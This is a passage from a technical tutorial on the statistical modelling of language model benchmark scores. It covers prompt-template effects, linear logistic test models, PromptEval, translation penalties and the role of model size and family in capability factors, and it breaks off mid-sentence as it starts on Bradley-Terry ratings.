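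The pattern of missing runs therefore matters more than their number. In the example with A and B, the evaluator can still estimate the ability gap after dropping both runs under Q, but not after dropping A under Q and B under P. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings by language models, deleted 3% of the ratings at random and found that no estimated source of variance changed by more than 0.001. The tutorial gives unreadable outputs as an example of missing ratings, but in practice unreadable outputs rarely occur at random. If a model breaks the required format mostly on hard questions and the evaluator discards those answers, the model's score will come mostly from easy questions.

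In *The Equivalence of LLTMs Depends on the Design*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) studied a similar problem with two groups of children who took the same three-item test. The first item's difficulty relative to the other two differed between the groups. The following example uses invented numbers and replaces the children with language models, the first group run under template P and the second under template Q.

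| Average log odds | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 under P | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 under Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 under P, if Q makes item 1 harder | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 under P, if Q makes items 2 and 3 easier | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Two explanations fit the first two rows equally well. The groups may be equally able and template Q may make item 1 harder by 0.8, or Group 2 may be less able by 0.8 and Q may make items 2 and 3 easier by the same amount. Running Group 2 under P as well would show which is right, since the explanations predict different results there. This is possible because a language model can take the test under both templates. Bechger and colleagues concluded that their case had no such remedy, because children from one group can't also belong to the other.

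### When template effects don't add up

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, ran a crossed evaluation of 15 small open models (135 million to 7 billion parameters) on 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, a science test. Each model answered every question under every combination of four instruction wordings, four option orders, and either zero or two worked examples in the prompt.

Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples in the prompt but lost by 16.6 with two examples. This reversal is much stronger evidence against additivity than a change in the size of the gap would be, because no choice of scale can remove it. Across ARC-Easy and three other benchmarks, Li and Ni found clear reversals in 16 of 270 comparisons between two models. Most of them involved Llama-3.2-3B, and on ARC-Easy its drop disappeared when the two examples were given as earlier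 conversation turns instead of as text before the question. The additive equation may therefore be reasonable for most pairs of models but badly wrong when a particular model is given an awkward prompt format.

Averaging over the two settings produced an overall winner for 15 of the 16 reversals. Li and Ni recommend averaging only over features that aren't specified in the reported result and whose variants are interchangeable, such as wording and option order. If the setting is specified, as in "two-shot accuracy", they analyze each setting separately and declare an overall winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in all of them.

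Templates also interact with items. Li and Ni estimated how much of the variation in a model's results across items would persist under a different prompt. For a single prompt, this share was at most 0.65 for every model, so one template gives a rather poor measure of which questions are hard for a model. The additive equation has no term for this interaction. The interactions may average out of a model's total if there are enough items, but they make estimates of individual item difficulties less trustworthy.

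### Difficulty as a sum of item features

So far each item has had its own difficulty $b_j$, estimated without regard to the item's content. Wilson and De Boeck, in a textbook chapter on item response models, call this approach descriptive, because it records how items differ without explaining why. An explanatory model predicts the difficulties from known features. A classic example is the linear logistic test model, or LLTM, which according to Fischer grew out of the idea that an item's difficulty depends on the mental operations it requires. It keeps the Rasch equation and adds

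$$b_j=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{jk}w_k.$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $j$, such as the number of times the item requires a certain operation. The weight $w_k$ is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds, and $c$ is a constant. The weights are the same for every test-taker. If the weights are right, the equation predicts the difficulty of a new item before anyone has answered it.

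The weights are identified only if no feature is a weighted sum of the others and a constant. Equivalently, the feature matrix with an added column of ones must have full column rank. Suppose a benchmark contains mathematics questions with a difficulty of 1.0 and history questions with a difficulty of 0.2, and every mathematics question is long while every history question is short. Subject and length together account for the difference of 0.8, but the results cannot determine how much is due to each. Adding a few short mathematics questions would fix this. The same problem arises if an analyst includes question length, option length and their total as separate features.

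Full rank guarantees unique weights for a given table of features, but the table may be wrong. Bechger, Verstralen and Verhelst (2000) show in *Equivalent Linear Logistic Test Models* that researchers with different theories about the same items can produce models that fit identically. They also reanalyzed 300 people's answers to five items that supposedly required two operations in different amounts, and estimated weights of 0.46 and 0.96 for the operations. An item requiring each operation twice would then have a difficulty of $2\times0.46+2\times0.96=2.84$, leaving aside the constant.

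Two changes to the table of features improved the fit by nearly the same amount. One assumed that the fifth item didn't require the first operation, and the other that the fourth item required it once instead of twice. The log-likelihoods, −321.15 and −321.68, were too close to choose between the changes, but the second operation's weight was 1.38 with the first change and 0.95 with the second. Choosing between them requires knowing how people solve the items.

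*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes a related approach to language models, using more than 16,000 items per model, each annotated with what it demands. It points out that the LLTM estimates only one ability per test-taker, so the LLTM can't show that a model handles one kind of demand well and another badly.

The basic LLTM also assumes that the features explain difficulty perfectly. Two history questions with the same length and number of options would have to be equally difficult, which is plainly false for real benchmarks. Kim and Wilson (2020), in *Polytomous Item Explanatory IRT Models with Random Item Effects*, therefore describe a version with an error term for each item:

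$$b_j=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{jk}w_k+e_j.$$

The residual $e_j$ is the part of the difficulty that the features don't predict. *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, a guide to fitting such models with standard statistical software, includes an example of this version.

Leaving out the residual $e_j$ makes the weights look far too precise. Suppose a test has ten long and ten short items, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1. The difference in average difficulty between the two sets then has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{1/10+1/10}\approx0.45$, even if thousands of models answer every item, because testing more models adds no information about other long and short items. Without $e_j$, each additional model would count as new evidence about length, and the reported standard error would shrink towards zero.

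### Templates can be switched, item traits usually can't

The residual must also be uncorrelated with the features, which is often doubtful for item traits. Suppose length itself adds 0.1 to the difficulty of long questions, but long questions also need one more reasoning step, which adds 0.7. If the analyst records length but not the number of steps, the estimated weight of length will be 0.8. Adding more models or more items of the same kind will not correct this error.

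A template effect doesn't have this problem, because an evaluator can ask the same model the same question in two templates. Under the additive equation, the difference in log odds is $g_P-g_Q$. Ability, the item's features and its residual all cancel, including any traits nobody recorded. The evaluator still has to check that the templates differ only in the feature under study. If one asks for JSON and also leaves less room for reasoning, the difference combines both effects.

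Evaluators can also change some item traits directly. They can reorder the options, remove one, or pad a short question with irrelevant text, and compare the two versions of the item. But padding may not have the same effect as length in questions that are long because they contain more relevant information. Other traits, such as the subject, can't be changed without creating a different question. The LLTM weight for such a trait describes how difficulty varies with it across the benchmark's items. Interpreting that weight as the trait's effect requires an argument that the LLTM leaves out nothing relevant.

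### PromptEval

Crossing many templates with a large benchmark is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that estimates a model's accuracy under each of a given set of templates from a small share of the full grid. For one language model, the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ under template $t$ is

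$$\Pr(Y_{jt}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x_t)-d(z_j))}}.$$

The function $f$ converts the template's features $x_t$ into a measure of how well the model does with that template, and $d$ converts the question's features $z_j$ into a difficulty. If both functions are weighted sums, this is an LLTM with features on both sides. If each template and question has its own parameter, it is a Rasch model in which templates take the place of test-takers. Either version can be fitted as an ordinary logistic regression in a few seconds on a laptop.

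PromptEval then fills in the missing results. Suppose the evaluator tries a template on 20 of 200 questions, the model answers 15 correctly, and the fitted equation gives an average success probability of 0.70 on the other 180. The estimated accuracy for that template is $0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.70=0.705$. Repeating this for every template gives a distribution of accuracies. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

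PromptEval chooses combinations of template and question so that all templates get roughly equal numbers of answers, and so do all questions. It first picks at random among the templates with the fewest answers so far. From the questions that this template hasn't yet had, it then picks one of those with the fewest answers. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Picking combinations purely at random would leave some templates with very few answers.

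Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval by running 15 open models on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 templates, then hiding most of the results. They also used existing results on BIG-bench Hard and on LMentry, a set of simple language tasks. On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate the distribution over the 100 templates from 2% of the full grid, as many answers as two ordinary single-template evaluations produce. It was generally much more accurate than averaging the available answers for each template. Versions that used template features did best. Features that a small language model computed from the template's text worked on all three benchmarks, while simple ones such as the number of line breaks did poorly on LMentry.

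The smallest budget was 200 answers per task. For an MMLU subject with 230 questions, connecting all the questions and 100 templates would take at least 329 answers. With 200, the version with a separate parameter for each template and question can't identify all the differences between templates or between questions from the answers alone. Polo and colleagues still found that the feature-based versions estimated the median well with this budget, though the extremes of the distribution usually required more answers. Evidently, a typical score can be estimated well even when some pairs of templates can't be compared.

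PromptEval fits its equation to one language model at a time, so it can't separate that model's ability from the average effect of the templates. It recovers the spread of performance over the chosen templates, as intended. We can compare two models' medians if both were tested on the same templates and questions, but a different set of templates could change the result.

We could extend the equation to several models by replacing $f(x_t)$ with $\theta_i+g_t$. This might work tolerably on MMLU as a whole, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. It would probably fit badly within single subjects, where most models' best and worst templates differed by about 10 points on average, and Polo and colleagues found that no templates were consistently best across models. A realistic equation would have to let template effects vary by model, which brings back the ambiguity between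 sensitivity and loadings.

### How much of the variation comes from test conditions

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variance of scores into shares for models, items, templates and their interactions. A template's average effect is the same for every model run under it, so it can't change the models' ranking in a crossed design, where every model runs under every template. It can change the ranking when different models run under different templates. An interaction between models and templates can change the ranking in either design.

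In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models for the German public sector, the median model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Strong models scored clearly higher than weak ones whatever the prompt, but models in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move one by several places in the ranking.

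Such percentages depend on which prompts count as variants of one another. Messing requires variants to have the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, and treats them as a sample from a larger set. Averaging over more variants reduces their contribution to the error, but the scoring method's contribution remains until the evaluator tries other methods. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines variants more broadly, treating plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that imitate document retrieval as samples from one set of common strategies. Under Li and Ni's rule, these three kinds of prompt would probably count as separate settings.

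In their main analysis, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance only between items and prompt edits. The share assigned to prompt edits can therefore include differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, so they treat it as an upper bound.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to more than 4,000 open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43.1% of the variance, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2% and its type of deployment or tuning for 1.9%. The contributor's share includes unrecorded differences in training data, computing power and tuning. Someone choosing a model would count these differences as part of its ability, but someone comparing architectures would want to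 remove them.

The equation includes every combination of the four features, but contributors submitted only some of those combinations, and nobody can rerun a finished model with a different contributor. Hardy and colleagues call the crossing sparse and warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual higher-order interactions. The ranking of the four main shares was stable in their checks, but each share can still combine several causes.

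For example, Hardy and colleagues found in a separate analysis that models with the leaderboard's "chat template" label were 1.82 units higher on an ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 1.03 units lower on one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The second difference was much less stable. They use the label as a sign of instruction tuning, but it may also reflect the effect of the prompt format. Running the same models with and without the chat template would separate the two.

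### Language as a prompt feature

Language is like an ordinary prompt template in that an evaluator can give every item to every model in every language, but translation may change an item's difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* assumes that it doesn't. The paper compares English with 13 other languages for roughly 80 models, using questions about local culture and general questions that require no local knowledge.

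On the general questions, estimated ability was on average 0.79 lower in the local language than in English. On the cultural questions, it was 0.48 higher in the local language for Chinese and 0.42 higher for French, but lower or about equal for most other languages. The study treats the gap on general questions as a measure of language proficiency and subtracts it from the gap on cultural questions to estimate the remaining advantage of the local language. For Chinese, the general gap was −0.44, so this advantage is $0.48-(-0.44)=0.92$. It was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The study concludes that models can often access local knowledge better through the local language, but that weaker proficiency in that language hides this advantage.

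The two sets have no items in common, and each model has a separate ability for each set, so we can't compare ability levels across the sets. We can still subtract one set's gap from the other's, because each gap compares two languages on the same items.

The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal difficulty because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The general questions come from MMLU and were written in English, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose translation makes any item harder by $h$. The general questions are then too hard in the local language, which lowers the general gap by $h$, and the cultural questions are too hard in English, which raises the cultural gap by $h$. The local advantage is the cultural gap minus the general gap, so it is inflated by $2h$. It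 averaged between 0.68 and 0.95 across the study's four language groups, so a translation penalty of 0.34 to 0.48 would account for all of it. Native speakers checked the English translations and kept only good ones, which should make $h$ smaller but doesn't show that it is zero.

Comparisons between models are safer because a translation penalty that is the same for every model cancels out. The study found that models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France had a larger advantage in their home languages than other models did, which a uniform penalty can't explain.

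The subtraction also depends on the Rasch model's equal loadings. If the cultural questions had a loading of 0.5 and the general ones a loading of 1, a proficiency gap of −0.8 would show up as −0.4 on the cultural questions. The subtraction would then produce a local advantage of 0.4 that didn't exist.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gives some evidence of how similar item parameters remain after translation. It fitted item response models separately in each language to the answers of about 100 language models, using 11 languages for the MGSM mathematics problems and seven for MMLU. It then measured how similarly the items were ranked across languages, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean chance agreement. For difficulty in the Rasch model, agreement was 0.54 on MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the subject areas of MMLU. For loadings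 in the two-parameter model, it was only 0.19 on MGSM and between 0.13 and 0.32 on MMLU.

Hard questions thus tend to stay hard in translation, but with many exceptions. If translation makes some items harder and others easier, these changes may largely cancel in an average over hundreds of items. A translation penalty on every item would not cancel. The study's test for items that change under translation can't detect such a penalty, because it uses anchor items to remove any shift that all items share.

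A crossed design doesn't help measure the translation penalty, because every model gets the same translated text. An evaluator could instead translate a Greek question into English and back, then give models both Greek versions. Each model's ability in Greek is the same for both, so any consistent difference in log odds would come from the two translations.

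## Model size and family as known features

Each model has one size and belongs to one family, so researchers have to study these features by comparing different models, which usually also differ in training data and developer. Larger models score higher on most benchmarks, so an "ability" estimated from scores alone may largely reflect model size.

### A general factor that rises with size

Factor analyses of language model scores tend to find a broad factor that affects most benchmarks. According to Kearns, Burnell's *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analyzed 29 models and found three factors, the largest of which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Burnell suggested streamlining benchmarks to focus on tasks for each broad ability. Ilić and Gignac later analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance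 in scores. Model size explained 25% of the variance in that factor.

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, start from a similar summary of the scores. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). The observational version puts a few capability components in between:

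$$s_i=Wy_i,\qquad s_i\approx v_f+t_f\log C_i,\qquad y_{i,\text{new}}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b^{\top}s_i)}}.$$

Here $y_i$ holds model $i$'s scores on existing benchmarks, $W$ holds the principal component weights, and $C_i$ is its training compute. The vectors $v_f$ and $t_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. The last equation predicts the score on a new task, with $a$ and $b$ estimated from weaker models. Across 77 models and seven benchmarks, three components captured 96.7% of the variance, the first alone about 80%.

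Principal component analysis has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark. If a model loses points on one benchmark because it misreads the instructions, the lost points affect its capability components. Factor models have such a term, but earlier ones left out model size. Kearns's structured capabilities model is meant to fix both problems.

We would expect a factor to correlate with size if larger models are more capable, so a correlation isn't a problem in itself. The same correlation would also arise if size directly raised every score. A correlation of 0.70 means size predicts only about half of the factor's variance, so models of the same size can still differ a lot on the factor.

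### The structured capabilities model

In the notation used so far, with $n_i$ for the number of parameters, Kearns's model is

$$\theta_{ik}=\delta_k\log n_i+\zeta_{ik},\qquad y_{ij}=\mu_j+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda_{jk}\theta_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Each of five capabilities depends on size and on a remainder $\zeta_{ik}$, and the capabilities determine the scores up to an error for each task. Size has no direct effect on any task. Kearns writes this more compactly as

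$$B=L[w_n\log n]+E,$$

where $B$ is the table of scores, $L$ holds the loadings, $w_n$ holds the five values of $\delta_k$, and $E$ holds the errors. Taken literally, this would make all five capabilities exact multiples of log size. But Kearns describes the capabilities as having a residual, and the fitted ones are only partly predictable from size.

Kearns used model accuracies on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Dropping 181 models with incomplete results left 4,395, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The leaderboard counted the option a model gave the highest probability as the model's answer, so no model could lose points for an unreadable answer. This removes one plausible way for size to affect scores directly.

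Kearns also converted the accuracies to a logistic scale that allows for guessing. Apart from a shift and a change of units for each subtask, the conversion is

$$y'_{ij}=\ln\frac{y_{ij}-c_j}{1-y_{ij}},$$

where $c_j$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a subtask with four options, accuracies of 40%, 70% and 95% become −1.39, 0.41 and 2.64. The step from 70% to 95% is smaller than the first step in percentage points but larger on the new scale.

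The comparison covers four statistical models, which use either percentages or converted scores and either include or omit size. On the converted scores, adding size lowered the Akaike information criterion (AIC) from 222,038 to 218,743 and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from 222,703 to 219,439. Both criteria combine how probable the data are under the model with a penalty for the number of parameters, and lower values are better. But adding size made the absolute fit worse. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between the correlations in the data and those the model implies, rose from 1,547 to 2,127, and a related error measure, RMSEA, rose from 0.062 to 0.068. With percentages, adding size also improved AIC and BIC but raised RMSEA, from 0.088 to 0.089.

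These results are consistent. AIC and BIC improved because knowing each model's size makes its scores easier to predict. Almost any variable that predicts the scores well would have improved both criteria, so the improvement doesn't show that size acts through the capabilities.

Chi-squared is more informative about that assumption. Without size, the model has to reproduce only the correlations among the 19 subtasks. With size, it also has to reproduce the 19 correlations between size and the subtasks, and it has only five coefficients for this. That leaves 14 restrictions. If all of them held, chi-squared would rise by more than about 24 only 5% of the time, and it actually rose by 580. (Kearns doesn't report this test, but it follows from the published fit statistics.)

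So size seems to be related to some subtasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture. Size could affect those scores directly, or it could be related to a sixth capability. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, a standard procedure for choosing the number of factors gave six instead of five, though the sixth was marginal. The violation may be small in practice, since tests on thousands of models detect small deviations and the fit remained acceptable by the usual conventions. Many models on the leaderboard are also variants of one another, which makes the test look more decisive than it is.

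### What removed the dominant factor?

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant general factor is illusory. The original factor model, fitted to percentages without size, had one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the structured model also uses the converted scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing both models with the one that uses converted scores without size separates the effects of the two changes.

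| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors | $R^2$ between each factor and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Converted | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Converted | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

Logistic conversion of the scores reduced the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%, and adding model size then changed almost nothing. The drop therefore came from the conversion, and the result does not support the idea that the dominant factor disappeared because the statistical model accounted for size.

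Each factor's share of the variance is also weak evidence about whether a general ability exists. Rotating the five factors redistributes the variance among them without changing the fit, so one analyst can report a dominant factor while another reports two of similar size from the same data.

The factors in the structured model still correlate with size. One has an $R^2$ of 0.554, higher than the 0.474 of the supposedly illusory factor. This is expected because the structured model makes capabilities depend on size. A measure of ability with the influence of size removed would have to use the remainders $\zeta_{ik}$. On that measure, a large model would score no higher than a small one if each performed as expected for its size.

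Two other results from the same data suggest that size explains only part of what the subtasks share. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation a single component can capture, fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19. So most of the common variation remained among models of similar size. Some of it may still reflect scale in a broader sense, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

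### Predicting a subtask the model hasn't seen

Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict new results. In each of 19 rounds, Kearns left out one subtask and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit a regression on the lowest-scoring 80% of models to predict scores on the left-out subtask from the capabilities, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

On the converted scale, the average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant ($p=0.637$).

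That test treated the two sets of errors as independent samples. Both methods predicted the same subtasks, so it would be better to compare their errors subtask by subtask. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One subtask, on the order of events in time, contributes 70% of the total difference. Without it, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

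Even a clear win for the structured model wouldn't have shown that including size helps, because the model also uses latent factors instead of principal components and estimates them from converted scores instead of percentages. Any of these three differences could have produced the improvement. A factor model with converted scores and no size would have been a useful fourth model to compare, especially since its factors were so similar.

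The prediction from size alone has a much larger error, so scores on the other subtasks contain a lot of information about a model that its parameter count doesn't.

### A separate term for each family

Kearns's equation has no term for model family, so if every Qwen model does better than expected for its size, the equation attributes this to the individual models. Cai and colleagues include a family term by using the ability equation from *Sloth*, which models ability $k$ as the sum of a term $\alpha_{lk}$ for family $l$ and the effects of log size, log training tokens and their product. *Sloth* estimates a separate constant for each family, while Cai and colleagues treat the family terms as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, which lets them quantify the uncertainty in a family's strengths.

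The abilities then determine an index $\eta_{ij}$ for each benchmark, as in the measurement equation without direct effects. The expected score is

$$m_{ij}=\gamma_j+\frac{1-\gamma_j}{1+e^{-\eta_{ij}}},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the score expected from guessing. The actual score follows a beta distribution, which can take only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is $m_{ij}$ and its variance is $m_{ij}(1-m_{ij})/(1+\phi_j)$, so a larger $\phi_j$ means less noise. For example, with four answer options and an index of zero, the expected score is $0.25+0.75\times0.5=62.5\%$. If $\phi_j=50$, the standard deviation around it is about 7 percentage points.

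Cai and colleagues fitted the model to 285 open models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They used AIC to set the number of abilities at four and chose an anchor benchmark for each. MATH, for instance, loads only on the first ability, so that ability can be interpreted as mathematics. The other eight benchmarks can load on all four. The estimated slopes, with standard errors in parentheses, were as follows:

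| Anchor benchmark and ability | Log size | Log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: mathematics | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) |
| IFEval: following instructions | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) |
| HellaSwag: common sense | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) |
| BIG-Bench Hard: logic and language | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) |

Mathematics appears to depend more on the amount of training data, and common sense more on model size. The product term for size and data was close to zero except in instruction following, where it was 0.154, so the benefit of size for that ability grows with the amount of data.

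The statistical model also predicts well. Cai and colleagues withheld larger language models from families whose smaller members were in the data, and computed 95% prediction intervals for the withheld models' scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR were wide.

The slopes can give good predictions without being causal effects, but some of the paper's other uses of them require causal effects. For example, Cai and colleagues calculate how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. For a budget of about $6.4\times10^{22}$ operations, the best choice is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, and 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both solutions lie at the edge of the range that the calculation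 allows. The two model sizes differ by a factor of about 100, so errors in the slopes could make this very bad advice.

### If better developers also train larger models

Two assumptions are especially important for interpreting the slopes. The first is that size and training data affect scores only through the abilities. If model size raised HellaSwag scores directly, rather than through common sense, the slope for common sense would absorb at least part of that effect, because HellaSwag defines that ability.

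We can partly test this assumption with the data. Each feature has 12 total effects, one per benchmark, and the model explains them with four slopes, which leaves eight restrictions to test. If we assumed no direct effects on just the four anchor benchmarks, we could estimate the direct effects on the other eight, since each anchor loads on a different ability. But Cai and colleagues chose the anchors for the distinct skills they measure, which is no reason to think that model size affects anchor scores only through the abilities.

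The second assumption is that family terms are independent of the features. The normal distribution for $\alpha_{lk}$ has the same mean for every family, whether its models are large or small. The assumption would be false if developers with better data and staff also tended to train larger models.

Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 0.5 to ability in every family, and developer B's models have 0.6 more ability than developer A's at any given size. A trains models with 1 and 10 billion parameters, and B trains models with 10 and 100 billion.

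| | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Developer B | | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Within each family, the slope is 0.5. A single line through all four points has a slope of 0.8, because moving to larger models also means moving from A to B. A statistical model that assumes independent family terms combines comparisons within and between families, so its slope falls between 0.5 and 0.8. Overestimating the slope also understates the better developer's advantage. With a slope of 0.8, B's advantage at a given size would appear to be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

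*Sloth* avoids this problem by fitting separate constants for each family, which allows any relation between family quality and size. Its slopes come only from comparisons within families, so a family with a single model doesn't help estimate them. In Cai and colleagues' data, 285 models in 170 families provide at most 115 independent comparisons within families, so it is understandable to want to use differences between families too.

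The size of the error depends on how much weight those differences receive. It will be small if most of the information comes from families with several accurately measured models of different sizes. But collecting more families of the same kind would not remove it. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, but the proof assumes that the model is correct and that no other parameter values give the same distribution of scores.

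One remedy is to let the mean of the family term depend on the average size and training data of the family's models, which would recover the slope of 0.5 in the example. Even then, the slopes would be causal only if size were unrelated to other differences within a family, such as changes to the data mix for the largest model.

Cai and colleagues count a base model series and its fine-tuned version (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) as two families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Their standard errors are probably too small, because they treat the two family terms as independent even though the models share all their pretraining and can be similar in ability. In their comparison, Yi-1.5 and its chat version differ clearly in following instructions but only slightly in the other abilities.

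### Comparing models built on the same base

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treat the base model, meaning the pretrained model that others fine-tune, as a confounder that affects every capability, so they compare only models built on the same base. All versions of Llama-3-8B, for example, have about 8 billion parameters and the same pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain why one version outscores another.

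The data again come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this time from all six of its benchmarks. The leaderboard's record of base models was often unhelpful, so Jin and colleagues inferred the base from each model's name, architecture and size, which they could do for 3,360 of 4,576 models. Their main analysis covers more than 1,500 models.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the same principal components described the models built on each of eight common base models. For five bases, the components spanned nearly the same space, with distances of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed from those five by 0.23 to 0.36. A factor extracted from the whole leaderboard may therefore fit models built on some bases badly. When Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B, they filled in the missing scores more accurately using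 only that group than using the whole leaderboard.

To find causal relations among capabilities, they assume that three capabilities form a hierarchy:

$$z_1=\epsilon_1,\qquad z_2=w_{12}z_1+\epsilon_2,\qquad z_3=w_{13}z_1+w_{23}z_2+\epsilon_3.$$

These equations omit scale factors. The sources $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ should be statistically independent. The weights $w$ can differ between base models, but the conversion from capabilities to scores must be the same for all of them.

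The method first applies independent component analysis to each group, which finds combinations of scores that are as independent of one another as possible and requires sources that aren't normally distributed. It then looks for a single set of capabilities that could produce every group's components, with different weights for each group. The differences between base models help identify the capabilities, but not completely, because each capability can still contain an arbitrary amount of those before it in the hierarchy. Jin and colleagues used this freedom to align each capability with a benchmark as closely as possible.

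The method fitted best with Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as the base models. The first capability matched BIG-Bench Hard, the second IFEval and the third MATH. Jin and colleagues interpret the three capabilities as general problem solving, instruction following and mathematics, with each improving the next.

Jin and colleagues tested the second link by fine-tuning models on instruction-following examples. Accuracy on IFEval rose by 17 to 47 points. On MATH, it rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but it stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B, which wasn't one of the four bases. An experiment like this is better evidence than a pattern in leaderboard scores, but here it supports the link only for the Qwen models. Even their gains may not reflect better mathematical ability, because, as Jin and colleagues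 note, a model can score higher on MATH by following the instructions better.

The first link is less certain. According to Jin and colleagues' project page, adding two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, turned the first capability into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The other two capabilities stayed much the same.

Even when the base model is fixed, the people who fine-tune it differ. A skilled team may improve both reasoning and instruction following, which would make the two correlated even if neither affected the other. The assumption of independent sources rules out such a shared cause. Jin and colleagues allow small departures from this assumption and choose the solution that minimizes them, but we can't tell from the scores whether a remaining correlation comes from a causal link or a shared cause.

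### The same gap under three models

The three analyses attribute the same difference in scores to different terms. The table shows which term would account for each gap in BIG-Bench Hard accuracy, using results from Jin and colleagues and ignoring noise.

| Models and accuracy | Kearns | Cai and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (54%) and Qwen2.5-14B (61%) | Size and the individual models' remainders | Size and training data | Not compared, because the bases differ |
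| Llama-3-8B (46%) and Qwen2.5-7B (54%) | Almost entirely the remainders | Mostly family and training data | Not compared, because the bases differ |
| Llama-3-8B (46%) and its instruction-tuned versions (51% on average) | The remainders | Family | Capabilities changed by fine-tuning |

Kearns holds size fixed when estimating the remainders, so the remainders still include the effects of family, training data and fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues hold all the listed features and the family fixed, which does not allow two models that match on all of these to differ in ability. Jin and colleagues hold the base model fixed. If a base model directly raises the scores of all its versions by the same amount, the increase cancels when they compare those versions.

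For the first pair in the table, neither Kearns nor Cai and colleagues can tell whether Qwen2.5-14B is more capable or whether the benchmark favors larger models, because both assume that size affects scores only through ability. Jin and colleagues don't need that assumption, but only because they don't compare the two models.

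## Length and formatting as known features of the answers

The length and formatting of a model's answers change from prompt to prompt, unlike its size, so we can compare its long answers with its short ones. But the model produces the length and formatting together with the content, which makes them harder to study than a prompt template.

Most research on answer style uses votes instead of right-or-wrong grades. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a user writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes for the better one.

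### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model $m$ a rating $r_m$ and sets the log odds that A's answer beats B's to

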